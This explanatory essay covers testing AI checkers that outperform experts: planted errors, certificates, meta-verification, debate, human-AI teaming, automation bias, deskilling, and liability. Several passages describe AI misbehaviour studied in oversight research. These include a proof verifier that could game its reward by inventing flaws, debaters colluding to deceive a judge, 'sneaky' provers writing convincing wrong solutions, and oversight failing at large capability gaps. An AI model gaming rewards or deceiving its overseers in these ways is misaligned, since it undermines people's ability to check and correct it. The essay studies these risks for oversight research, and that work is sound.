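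The audit also relied on a single expert, who applied the guidelines Rosset and colleagues wrote for their own checker. Some of the eight may therefore reflect a stricter idea of success rather than carelessness. Because the expert looked only at runs labelled as successes, the audit couldn't reveal successful runs that the original experts had labelled as failures.

If expert labels can be this unreliable, testers need ways to find out what is true without simply asking an expert for a verdict.

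### Planting errors

People can measure the recall of a checker that is much better than they are by planting errors and seeing what share it finds. Someone who changes a minus sign on page 40 of a paper knows where the error is, even if she would never have found it herself. This method only measures recall for kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar). Each flawed solution usually comes with an expert's note on what is wrong with it. In science, experts wrote 191 flawed solutions to difficult questions. In medicine, AI models made all the errors on their own, which avoids the artificiality of planted errors but requires experts to find them.

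Recchia and colleagues gave these solutions to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table compares how often the best model and human experts correctly explained what was wrong.

| Flawed work | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
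| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |

The clinician in the first row could explain only about a third of the errors, while a model explained 80%. Clinicians could still produce the answer key for testing that model because the key combined the views of several of them. A group of experts can therefore test a checker that outperforms each of its members, at least until the checker also outperforms the group.

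A checker is less likely to pass a test by luck if it has to explain the flaw. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but it was worse at explaining the flaws. The hardest set consisted of flawed arguments that still reached the right verdict on a program. The best model explained what was wrong in 40% of them, and the experts did so in 26%. The experts' figure may be low partly because experts describe the same flaw in different ways. A Claude model graded each explanation against the answer key, which adds some uncertainty to these percentages.

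### Waiting for the outcome

Later events, such as a program crash or another laboratory's failure to repeat an experiment, can show that a machine was right and every expert wrong. Interval cancers provided this kind of evidence in the Swedish screening trial. A tester can also record a checker's verdicts on new papers and compare them with corrections and retractions over the next five years.

Comparing an expert and a machine by the mistakes people later find in their work can mislead if one's mistakes are harder to find than the other's. Suppose each passes 50 faulty papers. Readers later discover 30 of the expert's mistakes but only 20 of the machine's, because the errors the machine misses are subtler. The machine will seem to have passed a third fewer faulty papers than the expert, although both passed 50.

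People usually don't learn how rejected work would have turned out, but a software company can find out in some cases by running a random sample of rejected changes on a copy of its system, where a crash does no harm.

### Asking for a certificate

A checker can sometimes supply evidence that lets people confirm its answer without trusting the checker. Suppose a program has to decide whether dinner guests can sit at two tables with no enemies at the same table. If it answers "yes", it can supply a seating plan. If it answers "no", it can supply a ring of an odd number of guests in which each guest is an enemy of the next. The guests would have to alternate between the two tables around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can confirm either answer in a minute without knowing how the program found it.

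Computer scientists call the seating plan or the ring a certificate. Formal proofs are certificates too. Every other method in this section estimates how often a checker is right, but a certificate shows that it is right in a particular case.

Certificates exist only where someone can define exactly what counts as a right answer, and often for only one of the two verdicts. An AI code reviewer can support a rejection with an input that makes the program fail, but it usually has no comparable evidence for an approval.

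### Letting experts judge the evidence

When there is no certificate, a checker can still give reasons, and experts can judge those instead of the whole work. The 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's criticisms of it.

Rosset and colleagues measured how much a checker's reasons change people's minds. Outside annotators watched recordings of Fara-7B, a small model that operates websites, and judged whether it had succeeded at 106 tasks. They then saw the verdict and reasoning of the new AI checker, which used GPT-5.2. They changed 34 of their judgements, about one in six, and 33 of those changes were towards the checker's verdict. Nearly all the changes were from accepting a run to rejecting it.

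Some of these corrections were clearly right. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. An annotator had accepted the agent's choice because the agent had set the right search filters, but the checker pointed out a cheaper car in the search results. The annotator could confirm this just by looking at the screenshot again.

But the numbers would look much the same if the annotators had deferred to a confident explanation. A tester could check for this by mixing in plausible but false objections and counting how many the annotators accept. If they accept a third of the false objections, they can't reliably confirm the real ones.

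When experts check a checker's objections, they learn what share of them are correct (its precision), but not how many errors it missed. They also can't confirm an objection when they can't follow the reasons for it, which will happen more often as the work gets harder.

### Meta-verification

When experts are too slow or too few, developers can train a second AI to judge the checker's reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this meta-verification in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution.

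1. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
2. The researchers trained a model, called the verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then score it. They rewarded it for getting close to the mathematicians' score.
3. Mathematicians scored the verifier's reports, according to whether the problems existed and justified the score.
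4. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to score reports in the same way.
5. They trained the verifier again, this time making its reward depend on the meta-verifier's score as well.

The last three steps close a loophole. After step 2, the verifier could earn a full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing a problem to explain it. In step 5 its reward became

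$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score for the proof, $s'$ is the verifier's, $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the report, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If both scores are 0.5 but the verifier has invented the problem, the middle term is 1 and the meta-verifier should make the last one 0, so the verifier earns nothing.

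The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier was trained to get high scores from it, so some of the increase could come from reports that score higher without being better.

Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every report of a problem. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no attempt produced a confirmed problem, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

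Repeated attempts only help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. Suppose that for 90% of flaws, it has a 50% chance of detecting each one per attempt, and that it never detects the other 10%. One attempt misses 55% of the flaws, while 64 attempts, or even a million, miss 10%. The meta-verifier couldn't help with those, because it would have no report of them to examine. Proofs with these flaws would then enter the training data as correct.

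The best evidence that the system works comes from mathematicians who graded its proofs for several competitions. They found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Each proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. But mathematicians can still grade competition proofs, so these results can't show how well the system would check proofs too hard for them to grade.

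### Debate

Meta-verification misses problems that the checker doesn't report. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which gives another AI a reason to look for them. Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a less capable judge, and each tries to win by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose the systems disagree about the total of 1,024 bills, and the judge has time to look at only one bill. She asks each system for the totals of the first and second halves. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single bill. She looks at it and sees which system gave a false figure for it, without adding anything up.

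Recchia and colleagues explain that debate rests on the assumption that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If so, honesty is the best way to win. The assumption holds in the example because an honest system knows all the subtotals. In other cases, a system may know that a long argument reaches a false conclusion but be unable to find the faulty step, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

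An honest system may also be unable to explain why it is right. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word in a document. It may recognise the most likely word from thousands of small patterns that it can't describe, and training it to win debates could teach it to choose a word that is easier to defend. The two debating systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

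Later versions of debate try to fix some of this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions mathematical guarantees for "doubly-efficient" debate, which is meant to keep the work manageable for both the honest system and the judge. In prover-estimator debate (2025), one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to point to the mistake.

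Prover-verifier games, a related method, train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a small verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The helpful model's solutions became easier to check, but the model solved slightly fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists all of these methods under scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

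### Do weaker judges do better with a debate?

Experiments have mostly favoured debate, though they compared it with a weak alternative. Recchia and colleagues summarise three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges gave more correct answers after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned that adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so it argued for the wrong one about half of the time. In many of these experiments, the judge's only disadvantage was that she couldn't read a story that the debaters had read. If machines outgrow experts, the experts will have a different disadvantage, because they will be able to read everything but won't understand it.

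In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability widens. They rated language models on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and had them debate questions about common misconceptions and judge the debates. Models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at winning debates. If that pattern holds, making debaters more capable doesn't make them harder to judge, which is encouraging for debate as a method of oversight.

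Their estimate for a large gap is much less encouraging. With a difference of 400 points, at which the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%, they put the chance of successful oversight by debate at 51.7%. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. (In three other games, where random play almost never wins, the estimates were between 9% and 14%.)

When a checker is much more capable than the people testing it, they could try to supervise it in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculate that this sometimes works better than a single large step. But every stage has to succeed, and five stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues used simple games and told the models to deceive, so the exact percentages probably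 don't carry over to real work.

### How many test items are enough?

Even with perfect labels, showing that a checker almost never fails takes a very large test. If it accepts a share $p$ of wrong items, the chance that it accepts none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

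The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the false acceptance rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 wrong items, and the checker must reject all of them. If it accepts one, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 4,700 wrong items.

Only wrong items count towards the 3,000. If 1% of ordinary submissions are wrong, she would have to check about 300,000 to find that many. Planting errors is much quicker, but 3,000 versions of the same mistake are closer to one test than to 3,000.

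Disputed labels matter most here. If 15 of the 3,000 items labeled wrong are actually right, a perfect checker will accept them and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 0.5%, five times the limit. To confirm an error rate of one in a thousand, the tester needs labels with an even lower error rate, and eight bad labels out of 30 is far too many.

### Can an AI judge save the experts work?

Expert labels cost a lot, so a tester might have experts label a few items and an AI judge label the rest. Suppose the judge approves 90% of a checker's 10,000 verdicts. Experts examine 200 of these and approve 82%, while the judge approved 88% of the same 200. The judge was six points too generous, so the tester corrects her estimate from 90% to 84%. In general, with $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $s$ for the expert's, the estimate is

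$$\text{average of } \tilde{s} \text{ on the large set} + \text{average of } (s - \tilde{s}) \text{ on the small set}$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is, but a poor judge makes the correction noisy. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this or any other unbiased method could save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', adding unlimited free labels from the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by

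$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, so the multiplier is at most 2. A test that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

The saving is usually smaller. Suppose a checker gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, and an AI judge labels 900 of the 1,000 verdicts correctly but approves 50 bad ones and rejects 50 good ones. Only half of the 100 verdicts it rejects are bad, so its rejections are a poor guide to how often the checker is wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.2, so the tester still needs about 800 expert labels instead of 1,000. When Dorner and colleagues tried this method with models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, it rarely saved more than half of the expert labels. The exceptions were mostly cases where a leading model judged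 a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can be as high as 20. So an AI judge could save a lot of work in testing a mediocre checker, but little in testing the best one available. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, though someone still has to find out what those rates are.

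### Who checks the last judge?

An AI judge that tests a checker needs testing too, and so does whatever tests the judge. Researchers studying AI judges already face this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* compares judges with the correct scores for 54 pieces of software, but people had scored only 15 of them, and a model that the researchers had adjusted to match those people scored the other 39. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint pointed to the real error, and no person checked its decisions. The paper advises readers to rely on its other results, which come from existing labels or a separate checking program.

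Adding another judge still leaves the problem of how to check the judges, because nobody can tell how many mistakes they share without the set of correct answers that was missing in the first place.

People can settle some disputes about a checker's claims by running an experiment instead of asking more reviewers for their opinions. If an AI reviewer claims that a program loses data when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, someone can enter "O'Brien" and see what happens. That person doesn't need to be a better programmer than the reviewer. There is no such experiment for a claim that a study asked the wrong question, so the tester has to rely on somebody's judgement.

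## What does human approval add when the machine is more accurate?

A person who can overrule an AI checker will correct some of its mistakes, but she will also overrule it when it is right. If she is less accurate than the machine, she can easily do more harm than good.

### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose a machine and a person each accept or reject the same 1,000 items. The machine is right 95% of the time, the person is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

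| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 807.5 | 142.5 |
| Machine wrong | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The machine and the person disagree on 185 of 1,000 items, and the person is right on 42.5 of those, or 23%. If her verdict always overrides the machine's, accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

If she could always tell which of them was right, accuracy would rise to 99.25%. Her value therefore depends on which disagreements she decides to win. If she overrules the machine on a share $a$ of the items where only she is right, and on a share $b$ of those where only the machine is right, the accuracy is

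$$0.95 + 0.0425a - 0.1425b$$

She improves on the machine only if $a$ is more than about 3.4 times as large as $b$. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, accuracy falls to 90%. If she corrects 60% of its mistakes in those disagreements and overrules 10% of its right verdicts, accuracy rises to 96.1%.

If the two tend to make the same mistakes, she is right in a smaller share of their disagreements. If both are wrong on 30 items instead of 7.5, that share is only 14%.

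A programmer who overrules the machine is more likely to be right when she has information it lacks. She may have heard from a customer that a feature must work offline, although nobody wrote that in the specification. If she rejects a change for that reason, her 85% average is a poor guide to whether she is right. An organisation could therefore let her overrule the machine only when she can name a fact it lacked or point to an error that someone else can confirm.

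### How well people and AI do together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

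When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, people will become worse at choosing when to overrule a machine as it overtakes them.

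These experiments are old by the standards of AI. Comparing each combination with the better partner also makes the combinations look slightly worse than they are, because part of the better partner's score may be luck.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment consisted of one session with about 30 tasks, and nobody told the participants which answers were right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found that when participants saw the AI's explanations and also learned the right answers, the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. When participants saw explanations but weren't told the right answers, the pair did worse than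 the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations.

The first estimate is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback. Even if feedback helps, a referee may never learn that a paper she approved was wrong.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

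Those physicians may not have known how to use the model well. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. In a randomised trial with 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's final score. The new design brought doctors close to the AI's level, but the trial gave no evidence that they could exceed it.

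*AI Consilium* (2026) mentions another trial, in which doctors made decisions about patients' care. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human–AI teams. Both findings can hold because a doctor can improve with an AI's help and still be less accurate than the AI.

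### Automation bias

People sometimes accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors followed wrong advice and how often they ignored correct advice.

In one study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw the answer from an AI system built on Llama-4 Scout and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

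The published counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |

When only the physician or only the AI was right, it was the physician 22% of the time, almost the same as in the earlier calculation. The physicians kept 31 right answers when the AI was wrong, but ended up with 67 wrong answers when it was right. They didn't defer blindly, but they weren't selective enough about when to defer to be more accurate than the AI.

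The citations strongly influenced whether physicians deferred to the AI. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing evidence for it.

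These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations experimentally. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from answering each question twice. But the result suggests that an AI reviewer's reasons and quotations won't reliably protect people from its mistakes, since they can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with the help of an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to change their minds 67 times about whether the percentage was above 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

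*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that found much less harm. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of these, so they had few chances to be misled. By the trial's strict definition, they adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of those 120 observations, or 10%.

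People probably defer to AI for several reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, so deference may be a particular problem when reviewing long proofs or large programs. Agreeing with the AI may also feel safer, because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, as the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out in a quote in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

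Approvers may also stop paying attention when a machine is almost always right. An essay in Social Europe describes newspaper editors who now read every AI-written summary before publication, and warns that an editor who finds nothing wrong for a month will read less carefully. If one summary in 1,000 is wrong, an editor who reads 50 a day will see an error about once every four working weeks.

### Do experts lose their skill?

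Approval is worth less if the approver's judgement gets worse. If the person in the first example dropped from 85% to 75% accuracy, she would be right in 14% of disagreements with the machine instead of 23%.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting growths. The study covered only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

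The timing fits a loss of skill, but other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that specialists with more than 27 years of experience would lose their skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. The patients may also have differed, since nobody randomly assigned them to the two periods.

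Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If a machine reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to examining the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their own study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

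A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the AI system GI Genius. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

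This doesn't refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary change in habits could explain both results.

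### Training future experts

Junior programmers, radiologists and referees learn partly by checking routine work and finding out what they missed. If machines take over the routine checks, retiring experts may have no successors able to judge the hard cases, and fewer people would be able to label the examples used to test the machines. An employer saves money as soon as it automates junior checking, but the shortage of senior experts may appear ten years later and affect other employers too.

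AI can help or hinder learning, depending on how people use it. The essay in Social Europe describes an experiment with secondary-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave answers did better during practice but worse in the exam than students who had never used it. A version that gave only hints did not harm exam performance.

In medicine, the evidence is too limited to show what happens to trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors, using existing records. In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors found more growths while using the AI and showed no significant gain or loss after they stopped using it. Three of them did 25 or fewer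 colonoscopies in that last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also simpler than judging a proof or a study's design. A trainee who sees a box around a growth can learn what it looks like, but one who reads an AI's list of errors may not learn how to search for them.

### Ways to divide the checking

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI in advance. In these experiments, the combination did slightly better than the better partner working alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The figures in the table are therefore calculated, using the same 1,000 items, 95% accurate machine and 85% accurate person as before.

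| Design | Items the person reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides everything | 0 | 950 |
| The person reads everything and always prevails | 1,000 | 850 |
| The person judges first, and a panel settles disagreements | 1,000 (the panel reads 185) | 974 |
| The person decides the 100 cases the machine is least sure of | 100 | 965 |
| The person audits 100 random verdicts without changing them | 100 | 950 |

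**Approval of everything** takes the most work for the least certain benefit. If the person always agrees with the machine, she reads 1,000 items without improving on its 950 correct verdicts. A manager can find out what her approval adds by planting known errors among the items the machine has passed. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage.

**Independent review** prevents automation bias in the first verdict, because the person records her judgement before she sees the machine's. It also produces a list of disagreements for a panel to settle. The table is based on the assumption that the panel is right on 90% of these. Nobody looks again at the 7.5 items on which the person and the machine are both wrong.

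Simply letting the person revise her first answer may not help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first, and they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI also needs to work independently of the person. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but found signs that the answer influenced it anyway.

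**Escalation** saves the most expert time if the machine can identify its doubtful verdicts. The table assumes that the 100 least certain cases contain 30 of the machine's 50 mistakes and that the person is still right on 85% of those cases. If she finds them hard too and gets only 65% right, the total number of correct verdicts falls to 945, which is worse than the machine alone. Either way, she never sees the other 20 mistakes.

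A team can also let the machine's rejections stand and send everything it accepts to an expert. This suits mathematical research, where an AI may produce hundreds of attempted proofs, only a few of them valid. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called OSVERIFY, which is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

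With $p$ for the share of solutions that are invalid, $r$ for the machine's recall and $f$ for its false alarm rate, the number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one is

$$1 + \frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)(1-f)}$$

OSVERIFY splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts, and a language model looks for errors in each part and in the whole. A model then judges several times whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if a large enough share of the judgements on any one error are yes. In the baseline method, voting, a model repeatedly judges whether the whole solution is right.

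Nie and colleagues compared OSVERIFY with voting in October 2026 on three sets of mathematics problems, using gpt-oss-120b. With at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, OSVERIFY left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did. Training the model that judges the suspected errors increased the reduction to 57%.

On Putnam competition problems, voting rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions and OSVERIFY rejected 70.4%. If 20 of 1,000 solutions are valid and each method keeps 19 of those 20, an expert would read about 33 solutions for each valid one after voting, and about 16 after OSVERIFY.

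The saving could be smaller in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same problems they reported results on. On research-level problems, OSVERIFY without the extra training still passed 42% of the invalid solutions. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for a model to solve reliably. They also treat expert review as the final test, so the method saves experts' time but can't correct experts who are less accurate than the machine.

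In a separate test with stronger models, OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

**Random audits** fix few mistakes but can reveal when a machine gets worse, even if the auditor is less accurate than the machine. In the example, the auditor disagrees with 18.5% of the machine's verdicts. If an update cuts the machine's accuracy from 95% to 85%, she will disagree with 25.5%. In an audit of 400 items, that means about 102 disagreements instead of 74, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 95% to 93% would add only about six disagreements, too few to distinguish from chance.

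Audits could also give junior staff some of the practice they lose to automation. They could check the sampled items without the machine's help, then see its verdict and learn how a panel settled each disagreement.

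## Who is responsible, and who audits the machine auditors?

A radiologist who signs a report states a judgement, accepts liability if she was careless, and gives the patient someone to challenge. A machine can take over the judgement and may be better at it. But it can't pay damages, lose a licence or answer questions at a hearing, so a person or an organisation must still be responsible for the report.

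### Who pays for a mistake?

When AI takes over a check, liability can move from the person who used to do it to the company that makes the system. The company behind IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease on its own, has accepted liability for the system's performance and taken out malpractice insurance. This puts the cost of errors on the company, which is best placed to reduce them.

It also makes machine checking more expensive than it looks. If two in every 10,000 approvals led to a claim of $100,000, insurance would have to cost at least $20 per approval. The AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference cost less than a dollar each, but that price presumably didn't include insurance against missed errors.

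A hospital might prefer to have a doctor sign every verdict but give her only ten seconds to read each one. She would catch few errors, but the hospital could blame her for the ones she missed. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out that a promise of "human review" doesn't specify what the reviewer sees, how long she has, or whether she can reject the output without being penalised. A reviewer who has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day may have the formal power to reject them but rarely use it.

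The article also distinguishes a rule from the mechanism that carries it out and from the evidence that the mechanism worked. An approval record may show only that someone clicked a button. To find out whether the doctor is really checking, the hospital would need to know what information she had, how long she spent and how often she disagreed with the machine.

### Who hears a challenge?

When an AI reviewer rejects a paper, the author needs to know why and be able to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Asking the same AI to review the paper again is a poor appeal, because it may repeat its mistake, and a second review also gives a paper it was right to reject another chance to pass. If the AI said an equation was missing, the author could instead show an editor the page it is on. The editor can confirm that the equation is there even if she is worse than the AI at checking papers.

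Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right of this kind. Under Article 22, when an organisation is allowed to make a decision about someone entirely by machine, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, that person can usually demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Refusing a loan can qualify as such a decision, but it is less clear that rejecting a paper would.

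Appeals mostly correct false alarms. An author knows when her paper has been rejected, but a woman whose mammogram the machine has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain until she develops symptoms, and the readers of a faulty paper may never discover the error. So a journal that receives few successful appeals has learned something about how often it wrongly rejects papers, but almost nothing about how often it wrongly accepts them.

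### What the law requires of a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to repeat the machine's check. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts the authority concerned.

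These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as marking exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. Refereeing papers and reviewing code aren't on the list, so Article 14 won't normally cover either.

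Some professional rules go further and require a named person to be responsible. In the United States, every mammography report must identify the physician who interpreted the images. If a clinic had no physician read the scans its AI judged normal, it would have nobody to name on those reports, however accurate the AI was. EU law requires the auditor who leads a company's audit to sign the report personally, even when she works for a large firm. In the US the firm signs, but it has to disclose which partner led the audit. None of these rules stops the doctor or auditor from using AI.

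### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have tried to set a similar rule for themselves. In June 2026, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It states that when researchers use automated techniques in published work, responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". It also states that referees who use AI should disclose how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make. The declaration isn't binding, though journals could adopt its terms.

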